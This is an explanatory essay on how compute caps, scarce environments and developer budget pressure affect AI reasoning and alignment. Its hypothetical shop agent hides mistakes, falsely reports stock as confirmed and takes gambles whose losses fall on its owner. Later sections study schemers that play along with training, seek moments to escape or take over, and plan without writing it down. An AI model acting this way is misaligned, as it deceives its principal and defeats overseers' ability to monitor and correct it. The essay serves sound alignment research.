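# Compute limits, scarce environments and developer budget pressure: three kinds of scarcity in arguments about AI

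## Three things that "scarcity" can mean for an AI system

A scarcity argument is any argument that a shortage of some resource, such as computing power, energy, cash, time or staff, makes an AI system reason or behave better or worse. People who make these arguments often don't say which of three kinds of scarcity they mean. A *compute limit* is a cap on the computation an agent can use for its own thinking, whoever imposes it. A *scarce environment* is a real or simulated world where the things an agent needs for its task or survival are in short supply. *Developer budget pressure* is a shortage of money, time, staff or computing power at the company building the AI, which can lead the company to do less safety work.

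All three kinds of scarcity can occur in one small case. Suppose a hardware shop hands its purchasing to an AI agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can adapt, use tools and act on its surroundings to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. This one reads the shop's sales records, asks suppliers for prices and places orders. The shop's owner is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. It is October, and the agent has to buy heaters for the winter.

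To save money, the owner limits the assistant to 500 tokens of reasoning per order, about a page of text. Tokens are the word-sized units in which language models read and write, and OpenAI, like most sellers of such models, charges by the token. The assistant runs on a *reasoning model*, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps use tokens too. OpenAI says in its guide for developers that reasoning about a single problem can take from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. It advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 for the reasoning and answer together, which is 50 times the shop's limit. If the model reaches its limit before it finishes reasoning, the owner may pay for the reasoning and get no answer.

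The shop is also poor. It has £900 in the bank, the wholesaler has forty heaters left, and two bigger shops want them.

The company that made the assistant was also racing a competitor, so it cut testing before release from three months to a week. Nobody there tested the assistant with a supplier who lies about stock. Something similar has happened in the real industry. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that testers had days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model, whereas GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing.

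### The argument for scarcity and the argument against

The favourable form of the scarcity argument is that an agent with few resources must work out what matters, and thinks better as a result, while an agent with plenty has no need to choose. "Constraints force prioritization," writes stone vell in *The Survival Paradox*, a post on a programmers' site. The post has no data. It also moves from a language model with few tokens to a machine with little energy in consecutive sentences, then supports both cases with the example of the human brain, which runs on 20 watts.

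*AI Safety Through Operational Physics*, a forum post that uses a good deal of formal logic, extends the argument from thinking well to behaving well. It claims that limits on an agent's computation, information and time can make it safe without anyone having to specify human values. According to one theorem in the post, an agent with finite resources can do only finite harm, since each harmful act uses some of them up. Even if that is true, it does little to protect the shop's owner, because an order that empties the bank account might take forty tokens to write. The scheme also requires the agent to use resources to criticise every action before taking it. Much of the promised safety may come from that rule rather than from scarcity, and an ordinary token cap doesn't set aside any tokens for such criticism.

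The unfavourable form starts from the same shortages. An agent that has to stop early skips its checks, and a developer in a hurry ships faults that it would otherwise have found. Scarcity in the environment can also distort an agent's choices. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) start from problems in which running out of a resource ends the agent's run, and argue that this prospect changes what a rational agent does. In the shop example, if the business fails, the assistant's task is over but the owner still owes the wholesaler, so a gamble that looks fine to the assistant can look terrible to the owner.

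The same shortage can make an animal more cooperative or less. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI system that wants rewards to a hungry dog, an analogy it takes from Lukas Finnveden. Hunger makes the dog more responsive to food, so it may try harder to do what the trainer asks, but only while obedience looks like the best way to get fed. If the trainer can't see the dog, or there is a spilled bag of food nearby, a hungry dog is much less inclined to help.

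### Who is short, of what, and when

Any case of scarcity can be classified by asking who lacks what, and whether the shortage occurs while the agent is thinking, while it is acting, or while a company is building it.

| | Who is short | Of what | When the shortage acts | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | The agent | Computation for its own thinking | While the agent thinks | 500 tokens of reasoning |
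| Scarce environment | The agent, or the principal it acts for | Things that the task or the agent's survival requires | While the agent acts | £900, forty heaters, two rivals |
| Developer budget pressure | The company that builds the agent | Money, time, staff or computing power | While the company builds and tests the agent | One week of testing |

The same resources can run short in all three rows, so naming the resource doesn't show which kind of scarcity is meant. Time can mean the seconds a customer will wait for an answer, the days before the heaters sell out, or the weeks before a release date. Money can mean the token bill, the shop's bank balance, or the developer's funding. "Compute" is also ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues define it as the hardware, software and infrastructure for developing *and* deploying AI, which includes both the chips a developer uses for testing and the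 processing a customer rations.

The three shortages affect the heater order in different ways. The token cap doesn't change the suppliers or their prices, but it limits how many quotes the assistant can check before it has to commit, say two out of nine. The lack of cash changes the available options and the consequences of a mistake, and would do so even for an agent with unlimited time to think. The missing tests affect the assistant itself. Its tendency to trust lying suppliers was there before the shop installed it, affects the developer's other customers too, and would remain even with a generous token budget and plenty of cash. The owner can raise the token cap quickly by editing a setting, but finding cash takes longer, and the owner can do nothing about the developer's test schedule.

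Part of this division goes back to Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* opens with a 1955 passage in which he asks for a theory of rational behaviour that fits both the computational capacities of organisms and the kinds of environments they live in. Simon pictured rationality as a pair of scissors. As Petracca explains in *A double-edged metaphor*, one blade stands for the agent's cognitive limitations and the other for the structure of its task environments. A compute limit belongs on the first blade and a scarce environment on the second, though scarcity is only one part of an environment's structure. Neither blade covers developer budget pressure, because the organisms Simon was writing about have no developer.

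Writers on AI sometimes group different kinds of scarcity together. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements that affected people would reach, with more or less effort depending on the case. It describes AI systems as subject to "constraints on computation, time, capital, and data availability", and two of its examples use extra computation at different stages. In Constitutional AI, a training method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers against a written set of principles, so the developer bears the extra computation while building the model. In Deliberative Alignment, a model reasons about policy guidelines before it replies, so every reply requires extra computation. Treating both as one constraint may be harmless when deciding how much deliberation a moral choice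 deserves. An argument about scarcity needs to separate them, because the computation available for training affects which model gets built, while the computation available for each reply affects how long that model reasons.

### Six claims

Let *c* be the computation an agent may use for its own thinking, *r* the resources in the world where it acts, and *B* the developer's budget. In the shop, *c* is 500 tokens, and *r* includes cash and stock, minus whatever the rivals take. *B* includes time as well as money. In August 2026, after OpenAI had announced a pause, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that what matters is for labs to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, by choice or because they have to.

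"Scarcity improves AI" can therefore mean that lowering *c*, lowering *r* or lowering *B* improves AI. Each of these three claims has two versions, because "improves" can refer to reasoning quality or to alignment. Reasoning quality is how well an agent gets from its information to a conclusion that serves its aims. *Alignment* is how far an AI system's aims and conduct match what its principal, and people affected by it, would endorse. (Bengio and colleagues describe it as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and note that whose intentions these are depends on the context.) In the shop, the owner is the principal and the wholesaler is one of the people affected. If the assistant wins a discount by inventing a rival quote, it has reasoned well but behaved badly. If it honestly tries to serve the owner but misplaces a decimal point, it is aligned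 but has reasoned badly.

| | Claim about reasoning quality | Claim about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Lower *c* | With 500 tokens instead of 25,000, the assistant chooses suppliers better | With 500 tokens instead of 25,000, it deceives suppliers less |
| Lower *r* | With £900 instead of £90,000, it plans its orders better | With £900 instead of £90,000, it keeps closer to what the owner and the wholesaler would accept |
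| Lower *B* | A developer with less money and time builds an assistant that plans better | A developer with less money and time builds an assistant that deceives less |

The unfavourable form replaces "better" with "worse" in these cells. The answers can differ across the six cells. Someone could sensibly believe that a token cap improves the assistant's planning but does not improve its honesty, and that a developer's lack of money makes both worse.

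Each claim also needs a starting point. Cutting *c* from 50,000 tokens to 5,000 might only stop the assistant from rereading needlessly, but cutting it from 5,000 to 500 might stop it from reading the contract. Without a starting point, "less is better" applies to both cuts, and it is probably false for one of them.

An AI system's weakness is easy to mistake for alignment. According to another theorem in *AI Safety Through Operational Physics*, the set of actions an agent can derive shrinks as its resources do. Even if that is right, the assistant may lose the ability to ask its owner about an odd-looking quote before it loses the ability to place the fraudulent order. Similarly, a poorer developer might produce a weaker assistant that does less damage but whose aims are no closer to the owner's.

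### Borderline cases

A token cap that a customer sets is still a compute limit, even if the customer writes it in dollars. In *Budgets*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, Avilla (2026) gave an agent an open-ended market research task and a cap of ten cents. The platform added up the list price of the agent's tokens and paused the agent at twelve cents, since it enforces the cap only between requests. By then the agent had made eleven tool calls and sent no message. When Avilla raised the cap to five dollars, the agent carried on from where it had stopped and finished its report at a total of $1.83. The agent could not have bought anything with the ten cents except its own processing, so they belong to *c*, even though they look a lot like the shop's £900. The kind of scarcity depends on what the shortage keeps the agent from doing, whatever the unit or motive. If a developer short of chips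 gives every customer a low cap, the agent faces a compute limit, even though developer budget pressure is the cause.

Computing power that the agent can buy or earn is different, because it is also a resource in the agent's world. Suppose the owner lets the assistant pay for extra reasoning out of the £900. Any money it spends on reasoning then reduces what it can spend on heaters, and *c* depends on *r*. This case counts under both headings, and raising the price of tokens tightens both limits at once. Avilla's agent was not in this position, because it could not raise its own cap and had to wait for a person to do it.

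A limit creates scarcity only if it is a *binding limit*, meaning that the agent would use more without it. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, documentation for its Claude 4 models, warns that Claude may not use its whole reasoning allowance, especially above 32,000 tokens. If a model would stop at 30,000 tokens anyway, cutting its allowance from 60,000 to 50,000 creates no scarcity. Similarly, £900 in cash isn't a binding limit if the shop needs only one heater.

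A *perceived limit* is one that the agent believes in or has been told about, whether or not it exists. Anthropic offers a feature that sets a perceived limit separately from the enforced one. The customer names a number of tokens for a whole task, at least 20,000, and the model sees a running countdown as it works. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes the number as a "soft hint, not a hard cap". The model may exceed it to finish an action, and a separate setting enforces a hard limit on the output. The countdown can make the model stop early even when nothing has cut it off. If a customer's program mistakenly subtracts tokens from the countdown while resending the whole conversation each time, the model wraps up earlier than its budget allows. If the number looks far too small for the job, say 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, the model may decline the task, shrink it or stop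 partway.

So a limit can be perceived without being binding. A countdown that wrongly reads 500 does not change *c*. It may well change the agent's conduct, but that change is evidence about how the agent responds to a message. A limit can also bind without being perceived, which matters just as much for the favourable argument. If nobody mentions a hard cap to the assistant, it reasons as if it had no cap and is cut off mid-sentence. It never had a chance to prioritise, which is the step that was supposed to make it think better. The same distinction applies to *r*. An owner with £90,000 in the bank who writes "we are nearly broke" in the assistant's instructions has not changed how much money the shop has.

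## What theory says about an agent with limited computation

An agent that knows its computation is limited can plan around the limit, and economists, computer scientists and psychologists have spent seventy years working out how it should. Their theories are the best support for the favourable argument, because they describe agents that prioritise when computation is short, but they are not enough to establish it.

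### The best program for a small machine

Herbert Simon argued that real people and firms lack the time and calculating power to do what classical economics asks of them, which is to compare every available action and take the one with the highest expected utility (the value of its possible outcomes, averaged by their probability). He suggested that they *satisfice* instead, meaning that they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. The shop's assistant would be satisficing if it decided that £30 a heater was good enough, read quotes in the order they arrived and stopped at the first one under £30. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, cite a proof that satisficing is the best available strategy for some problems where gathering information uses up resources, provided the agent adapts its standard to the situation.

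Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), objected that work on satisficing tuned the standard but left the rest of the agent's design alone. They proposed choosing the whole program. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if it runs the best program that its machine can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over every program l in L_M

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is the set of environments the agent might meet, each with a probability. V is the average score that program l earns across those environments when it runs on M, and "argmax" means the program with the highest V. The score depends on what happens in the world, including delays, so a chess program loses if its clock runs out before it finds the perfect move.

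Bounded optimality avoids a regress that arises when an agent tries to work out how much thought each decision deserves. The agent has to think about that question too, and it is often harder than the decision itself. In bounded optimality, the designer settles the question beforehand for all the decisions the agent will face.

Russell and Subramanian solved the problem for simple agents that choose from a few procedures, each with a running time and a quality. If the agent knows its deadline, it should run the single highest-quality procedure that will finish in time. If the result loses a fixed amount of value every second, the agent should run the procedure whose quality minus that loss is highest. In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The best quality the agent can achieve is 0.7 with a deadline of ten seconds, 0.5 with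 six seconds and 0.2 with three.

This agent prioritises perfectly at every deadline and still does worse each time the deadline shortens. More generally, if a bigger machine can run every program that a smaller one can, at least as fast, its best program can't score lower, because it can also run the smaller machine's best program. In the notation of the previous section, raising *c* never hurts a bounded-optimal agent. The favourable argument therefore works only for an agent that falls short of the optimum and wastes computation when it has plenty. Such agents exist. Lieder and Griffiths cite a study in which people judging noisy evidence gathered more of it than they should have before committing to an answer. A cap on computation might help an agent like that, but only by compensating for a fault in its design.

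An agent can also do better if it knows the limit in advance. Suppose the deadline in the example could fall at any moment between zero and ten seconds, and the agent gets a signal when it comes and can then answer with its best result so far. Running the three procedures in order earns 0.25 on average, and no other order does better. An agent that learned the deadline at the start could pick the best procedure that fits, and would earn 0.37. So telling an agent about its cap can help even if the cap stays the same. Without any signal, Russell and Subramanian write, the agent is "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff". The shop's assistant is in that position when it has a hard cap that nobody has told it about.

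In one result, which requires more than one agent, the computational limit itself improves the outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. When players with unlimited reasoning play a fixed number of rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's 1985 theorem about players that are simple machines with limited memory. Under the theorem, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the number of memory states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. In the simplest case, a machine with fewer states than there are rounds can't count to the last round in order to defect there.

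This result supports the argument for scarcity, but only narrowly. The theorem assumes limited memory rather than limited thinking time, and constant defection remains an equilibrium. Cooperation between the players can also be bad for everyone else. If the players are the pricing agents of two rival wholesalers, their cooperation makes the shop pay more for its heaters.

### Putting a price on thinking

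Lieder and Griffiths adapted bounded optimality to the study of the human mind, under the name *resource-rational analysis*. They put a price on thinking. For a single decision, the best way of thinking is the one that maximises

expected value of the result − expected cost of the thinking

Computation has an opportunity cost, since time and attention that go into one decision aren't available for the next. If an AI assistant could save a shop £20 by checking all nine of its suppliers, but would use £25 worth of tokens to do so, it should check fewer. As computation becomes more expensive, rules of thumb that need less of it become the better choice.

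Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, development and learning have mostly solved this formula already, over a great many decisions, and have left people with simple rules that usually work. In their view, people use these rules instead of solving the formula in their heads. This is a problem for the favourable argument, because an agent shaped by one limit may not be adapted to a limit imposed later. Someone who learned a trade under time pressure may work well at speed, but a model that had 25,000 tokens for each problem in training may not have learned to work well with 500. The 20-watt human brain, which stone vell offers as evidence for scarcity, evolved under its energy limit, whereas the shop's owner caps an assistant that is already trained.

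### Resource rationality in ethics

In Resource Rational Contractualism, Levine and colleagues apply the same trade-off to moral decisions. Their ideal is the agreement that people would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. An arrangement's score is the product of each person's gain compared with no agreement, so it is zero if anyone gains nothing. An agent can seldom compute the ideal, so it chooses the method of deciding, such as following a rule or simulating the bargain, that has the highest expected score after subtracting a penalty for the resources the method uses.

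Suppose the shop's assistant could follow a standard rule about late deliveries, which takes almost no computation and leaves the owner and the wholesaler each 3 better off. The product of their gains is 9. Simulating a negotiation between them would find an arrangement worth 4 to the owner and 3 to the wholesaler, a product of 12. If the tokens for the simulation cost 1, subtracting that leaves 11, so simulating is better than following the rule. If tokens become five times as expensive, simulating leaves only 7, and the assistant should follow the rule.

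To test the idea, Levine and colleagues wrote 120 easy and 120 hard cases of the kind an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. The usual rule gives the right answer in the easy cases, but in the hard ones everyone affected would gain if the agent broke it. Models told to follow rules used few tokens and did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly perfect on both sets but used the most tokens. Models told to choose between the two methods according to the stakes and how unusual the case was scored in between on the hard cases and saved tokens on the easy ones. This third instruction helped the smallest model, OpenAI's o4-mini, the most.

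Levine and colleagues wrote both the cases and the correct answers, and they say that the causal link between tokens and accuracy needs more work. Even if the results are taken at face value, the most accurate method used the most tokens. The experiment supports reasoning less where a rule is good enough, but it gives no evidence that limiting reasoning improves moral judgement. The concern for other people comes from the formula, which multiplies together the gains of everyone affected.

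It is less clear whether language models make this trade-off without instruction. In *Resource-rational moral judgment* (2024), Wu, Ren and colleagues gave 200 people and three language models two dilemmas with varying stakes. In one, a doctor has ten patients waiting and can treat them in order of arrival or start with a more serious case. When the symptoms were more severe, people's approval of treating the first in line fell from 5.6 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's fell from 7.0 to 6.5, and its approval of treating someone else first rose from 3.4 to 4.8. But when asked simply whom the doctor should treat, GPT-4 picked the first in line every time.

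In the other dilemma, a stranger offers a man either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue. Mixtral, an open model, rated accepting the offer much more favourably at $5 million than at $50,000 (5.1 against 3.5), but almost always gave the neighbours none of the money. The stakes had no significant effect on GPT-3.5's answers in either dilemma, and it often failed the comprehension questions.

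Wu and colleagues call this evidence mixed, and it is of little use for predicting how today's models behave when their computation is capped. They varied the stakes but not the amount of computation. They also asked for each rating as a single number, so the models could not reason in writing. They include time limits in their suggestions for future work.

### The dropped safety check

An agent can follow any of these theories and still care about the wrong things. Suppose the shop's assistant, because of its training, values placing an order at 8 and confirming that the supplier has the stock at 3. Confirming the stock is worth 30 to the owner, who would bear the loss if the supplier were lying. Each task takes one unit of thinking.

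With two units of thinking, the assistant does both tasks, but with one it places the order and drops the check. If it valued the check at 30, as the owner does, it would keep the check and leave the order for later. The cap makes the assistant rank its tasks by its own values but doesn't correct those values. Deducting 5 from the assistant's payoff for each unit of thinking would have the same effect here, because the order would still be worth doing and the check wouldn't.

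An assistant with two units of computation behaves the same whether it values the check at 3 or at 30. The difference appears only when it has less computation. A tight compute budget could therefore be a useful test of what an agent cares about, although it would not correct the agent's values.

The favourable argument is stronger if the agent drops something harmful. Suppose there is a third task, hiding an earlier mistake from the owner, which also takes one unit. The order is worth 8 to the owner, the check 30 and the concealment −20. Whether a cap helps now depends on how much the assistant values the concealment.

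| Units of thinking | If concealment is worth 2 to the assistant | If concealment is worth 5 to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Does all three; owner gets 18 | Does all three; owner gets 18 |
| 2 | Order and check; owner gets 38 | Order and concealment; owner gets −12 |
| 1 | Order only; owner gets 8 | Order only; owner gets 8 |

If the assistant cares little about concealment, the first cut in computation more than doubles what the owner gets, and the second removes most of it. If the assistant cares a bit more, the first cut sharply reduces what the owner gets. Someone who knows only that computation became scarcer can't tell which column applies.

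A boundedly optimal agent would keep the check even under the tightest cap, as long as the score V is the owner's. Russell and Subramanian treat the score as part of the designer's problem, external to the agent, which need not represent it. Their theorems therefore exclude the case that an argument about alignment has to address, in which training has given the agent different values from the designer's.

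### Does deception take too long?

The middle column of the table suggests a more ambitious hope, that limiting computation during training might eliminate deception. If deceiving people always takes extra computation that doesn't help with the task, the developer could discourage it by favouring programs that use less computation. Alignment researchers call this preference a *speed prior*, a term taken from Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002), which is about prediction rather than deception.

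This argument addresses the worry that a model might have an aim of its own and behave well in training only so that developers will release it unchanged. Such a model must work out that pretending serves its aim, infer what the trainers want, and keep checking whether training is over. An honest model can go straight to the task. If the two perform equally well, a training process that penalises computation should favour the honest one. Unlike the argument about prioritising, this one doesn't depend on the agent responding sensibly to a limit, because the limit affects which agent training produces.

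In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argues against the strongest version of the claim, that the fastest program for a task will never be deceptive. He models the fastest program as the smallest circuit of logic gates that can do the task. He then considers tasks that themselves involve learning, such as "classify this image according to this training data". For a wide enough range of such tasks, the fastest program may do some machine learning of its own, searching for a model that fits the data and then running that model. The outer program is as fast as possible, but it need not search for the fastest inner model. It uses whichever model its search finds most quickly, and that model may be deceptive. Hubinger then combines all these tasks into one, so that the smallest circuit for the combined task contains the unsafe search.

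Readers of the post objected to the premise because a search is itself extra computation, so a minimal circuit might contain the search's answers and skip the search. Hubinger replied that a table of ready-made answers grows with every new task, while the computation a learning algorithm needs per task stays about the same, so at some point learning takes less computation. Another reader noticed that the proof uses no property of deception and would work for any trait. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a *set* of tasks has the trait on one of them, then some single task exists whose smallest circuit has it too. The argument therefore depends on whether such a set of tasks exists, which is plausible but unproven. Hubinger concludes that penalising computation might be part of a solution but can't be all of it unless someone finds a way to make the inner search obey the same penalty.

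Another problem with a pure speed prior, which its defenders accept, is that the fastest program for a set of training problems may be a lookup table, which is useless on anything new. So they combine the speed prior with a preference for simple programs, which training seems to favour anyway. A preference for simplicity alone is dangerous, since a program with a short, crude aim of its own may be simpler than one that contains a full description of what people want. They argue that the two preferences together can favour honesty.

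In an invented example, an honest program stores a description of the trainers' goal, which takes 10 units of storage, and runs in 5 units of time. A slow deceiver stores only its own crude aim and works out on each problem that it should please the trainers, and how. It needs 6 units of storage and 9 of time. A fast deceiver stores the trainers' goal, its own aim and a test for whether training is over, so it needs 12 units of storage and 6 of time. The fast deceiver needs more of both than the honest program. The slow deceiver needs 4 fewer units of storage than the honest program but 4 more of time, so training favours the honest program whenever it penalises a unit of time more heavily than a unit of storage.

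Nobody knows the real exchange rate. The calculation also assumes that a program divides neatly into an aim and a general-purpose engine for pursuing it, which may not be true of trained networks. And it covers only deceivers with a separate hidden aim. Suppose the shop's assistant has instead learned to produce reports that satisfy the owner. Writing "stock confirmed" without checking takes two or three tokens, while confirming the stock might take several hundred, so a penalty on computation would encourage the lie.

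In other cases honesty may take less computation. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a later post by Hubinger, starts from the hope that a penalty on computation time might select for models that report what they believe. Paul Christiano and two co-authors expressed this hope in a report on getting models to reveal what they know. A model could answer a question by looking up what it believes or by working out what a human would conclude, and simulating the human seems like much more work. Whether the penalty helps depends on which method takes less computation for a given task, and a trainer would have to find that out case by case.

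### How large is the cost of scheming?

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* is the most careful attempt to estimate the extra thought that scheming requires. Carlsmith divides it into the decision to play along with training, the search for a safe moment to escape or take over, and, optionally, sabotage in the meantime. The decision seems to him to take little thought. The search seems harder, at least for models not far above human level, if developers are monitoring closely and setting traps. He compares it to choosing the moment for a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep trying to trick people into attempting one. Sabotage takes the most thought, because the model has to do it and get away with it while humans are still in control. Deceivers also have to invent details and keep them consistent, while an honest agent can just remember what happened. Carlsmith expects this difference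 to matter more when cognitive resources are scarce.

Carlsmith then gives a rough estimate for the smallest part of a schemer's extra computation, deciding to play along. If a network performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input and this decision takes ten of them, it uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into the task. But a schemer might save storage by having a simpler goal. If representing a concept like honesty takes at most a millionth of a large model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the saving is at most 0.0001%. Carlsmith thinks it would be strange for this saving to outweigh the extra computation, so his best guess is that speed counts against schemers more than simplicity counts for them.

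The thousandfold gap is not decisive, because it compares a percentage of computation with a percentage of parameters, and one per cent of each need not matter equally in training. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and says that both effects could easily be too small to matter compared with other factors, such as when the developer stops training or how much room the model has for written reasoning.

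Developers could put scheming models at a greater disadvantage by imposing time pressure, limiting computation or setting subtler traps. Carlsmith warns that some of these measures come close to using less capable models. Hubinger is more pessimistic. According to a distillation of *How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, he accepts that deceptive models are slower, but doubts that models biased towards less computation could perform well enough to compete.

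A more basic objection is that ordinary training has no difference in speed to reward. It adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and structure stay fixed, so each pass through the network (the computation that produces one token) takes the same time whether or not the network is scheming.

A weaker form of Carlsmith's estimate still holds despite this objection, because he counts the steps that scheming takes away from the task. Losing those steps matters only if the task needed them. If the network has capacity to spare, scheming takes nothing the task needs, and the network's fixed size isn't a binding limit. The speed prior then becomes the claim that scheming crowds out work on the task. That claim holds for models working at the edge of their ability but fails on easy problems, where a schemer could do its scheming.

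### Models that choose how long to think

Reasoning models can vary how much computation they use, because they run one pass for every token they write and can write more or fewer tokens. A model that writes 50 tokens considering whether it is still in training therefore takes longer to answer. Developers can also train such models with a length penalty, which lowers the reward for a correct answer if the reasoning behind it was long. This gives training a way to compare fast and slow programs. Levine and colleagues propose a similar reward, based on both accuracy and efficiency, to teach models when a moral question deserves more thought.

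Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) conclude in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that resource rationality emerges without any reward for saving computation. They gave four DeepSeek and Qwen models puzzles in which the model must find which two of several variables determine an outcome. The models mostly tested one pair after another when there were few variables, but shifted towards ruling out many pairs at once as the number grew. They shifted less, or hardly at all, on problems whose logic makes ruling out inefficient. DeepSeek R1's reasoning grew steadily longer as the puzzles got larger.

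That reading is generous, because the researchers varied the difficulty of the puzzles but never the penalty for thinking longer. The results therefore show that models adapt to difficulty, which an agent with unlimited computation might also do. The researchers acknowledge that long reasoning may reflect the models' trouble keeping track of intermediate results rather than deliberate budgeting. Finding out how an imposed limit affects accuracy and conduct requires experiments.

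As a speed prior, a length penalty has benefits and drawbacks. It penalizes written tokens but not the computation inside each pass. By Carlsmith's figures, deciding to play along takes ten of the thousands of steps in a single pass, so a schemer might never need to write that decision down. Carlsmith lists making models plan in human-readable writing as one way to make scheming harder. A per-token penalty works against this because it rewards a model for doing the same planning without writing it down.

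Training can also reduce the computation a model uses for scheming without removing the aim behind it. The model can store the conclusion that it should please its trainers and reuse it, instead of working it out again on every problem. Carlsmith points out that a stored conclusion takes up parameters, so added complexity offsets some of the saved computation. He also suggests that once the stored conclusion is producing good behaviour, training might discard the aim that led to it. That would be the best result a speed prior could produce, but the argument doesn't guarantee it.

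The penalty on tokens also discourages honest reasoning. If the developer's scoring rewards finished orders but rarely detects a supplier's lie, training will tend to remove the tokens that the shop's assistant uses to confirm stock. The developer can prevent this by including problems where skipping the check lowers the score by more than the saved tokens raise it. The shop's owner can't shape the assistant this way, because its aims are already in place and a 500-token cap doesn't change them. If one of those aims is to deceive the owner, the cap only forces the assistant to divide its tokens between that aim and the others.

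## What theory says about an agent in a world where resources run out

An agent with unlimited time to think can still go bankrupt. Jarne Ornia and colleagues study such an agent with a model called a *survival bandit*. In mathematics, a bandit is a series of choices between options with uncertain payoffs, like repeatedly choosing which slot machine to play. In a survival bandit, the player has a budget and must stop when it runs out. Jarne Ornia and colleagues took the model from earlier work and added a principal, who may have to pay for losses that the agent does not bear.

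### A budget that can reach zero

In every round the agent picks an action and receives a reward R, which is negative if things go badly. A reward here is a real quantity, such as money won or lost. The agent's budget b then changes by this rule:

b_t = b_{t−1} + max(−b_{t−1}, R)

The agent's gains count in full, but it can't lose more than it has. If its budget reaches zero, the process stops and it earns nothing further.

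Because of this rule, the agent plans with a *clipped reward*, max(−b, R). If the shop's assistant has £900 and loses £4,000, it counts only £900 of the loss, and somebody else has to cover the other £3,100. Shareholders have the same protection, called *limited liability*, when a company fails owing money.

The value of an action then has two parts:

expected clipped reward now + expected value of the later rounds that the agent survives to play

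Limited liability encourages an agent to take risks because it caps the losses from a gamble but not the gains, while the need to survive encourages caution because an agent that runs out of resources forfeits every later round.

The agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as it can over a fixed number of rounds, and it has no built-in preference for or against risk. It knows the probability of every outcome and finds the best action at each budget by working backwards from the last round. In the notation used earlier, *c* is unlimited and only *r* is short. Any strange behaviour therefore comes from how the game ends, not from limited thinking.

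### An assistant with one answer left

In the example that Jarne Ornia and colleagues work through, an AI assistant is helping a person with a hard problem. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and at zero the person gives up on the conversation. A satisfied reaction is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme, deeply detailed one. If only one answer is left, the three actions have these values to the assistant:

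| Action | What can happen | Budget of 10 | Budget of 50 | Budget of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | Neutral for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Extreme answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 9 | 7 | 4.5 |

The last column gives the ordinary expected rewards, since a budget of 100 covers even the worst loss, and there the moderate answer is clearly best. With a budget of 10, losses of 20 and 100 both count as a loss of 10. The moderate answer is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the extreme one 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, so the assistant gives the extreme answer. If the person bears the losses in full, that answer is worth only 4.5 to them, 2.5 less than the moderate one.

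The assistant switches from the moderate answer to the extreme one when its budget falls below 50. Between 20 and 100, the budget covers the moderate answer's possible loss, so that answer is worth 7. The extreme answer is worth 9.5 − 0.05b, where b is the budget, which equals 7 when b is 50. Below 20, the budget also limits the moderate answer's loss, but the extreme answer is still worth more.

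An agent can even prefer a gamble that pays nothing on average to a sure gain. In another of the paper's examples, a silver coin always pays 1, while a golden coin wins or loses 10 with equal probability. With one round left, an agent with a budget b below 10 can lose only b, so the golden coin is worth 5 − 0.5b to it. This is more than the silver coin pays whenever b is below 8.

The shop's assistant could face the same temptation. Suppose it has one order left to place this season, and an unknown importer offers heaters on credit. The deal is equally likely to make £2,000 or lose £4,000, so on average it loses £1,000. With £900 in the bank, the assistant counts the deal as half of £2,000 minus half of £900, a gain of £550, and places the order. With £90,000, it would refuse. The owner, who has to repay the importer, would want it to refuse either way.

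### Long horizons and large budgets

The same poor agent becomes careful when many rounds lie ahead. Suppose the AI assistant has a budget of 10 and a long conversation to come. It benefits from getting above 20, where a single dissatisfied reaction can't end the conversation. It can get there safely by asking for detail eleven times. Or it can give one extreme answer and ask once, which takes two rounds but has a 5% chance of ending the conversation. The quick route saves nine rounds worth about 7 each, or 63 in total. The expected loss from a 5% risk exceeds that only if the rest of the conversation is worth more than around 1,200, or about 170 further rounds. This rough estimate agrees with Jarne Ornia and colleagues' exact solution, in which the assistant stops giving the risky answer once the number of rounds ahead reaches somewhere between 100 and 200.

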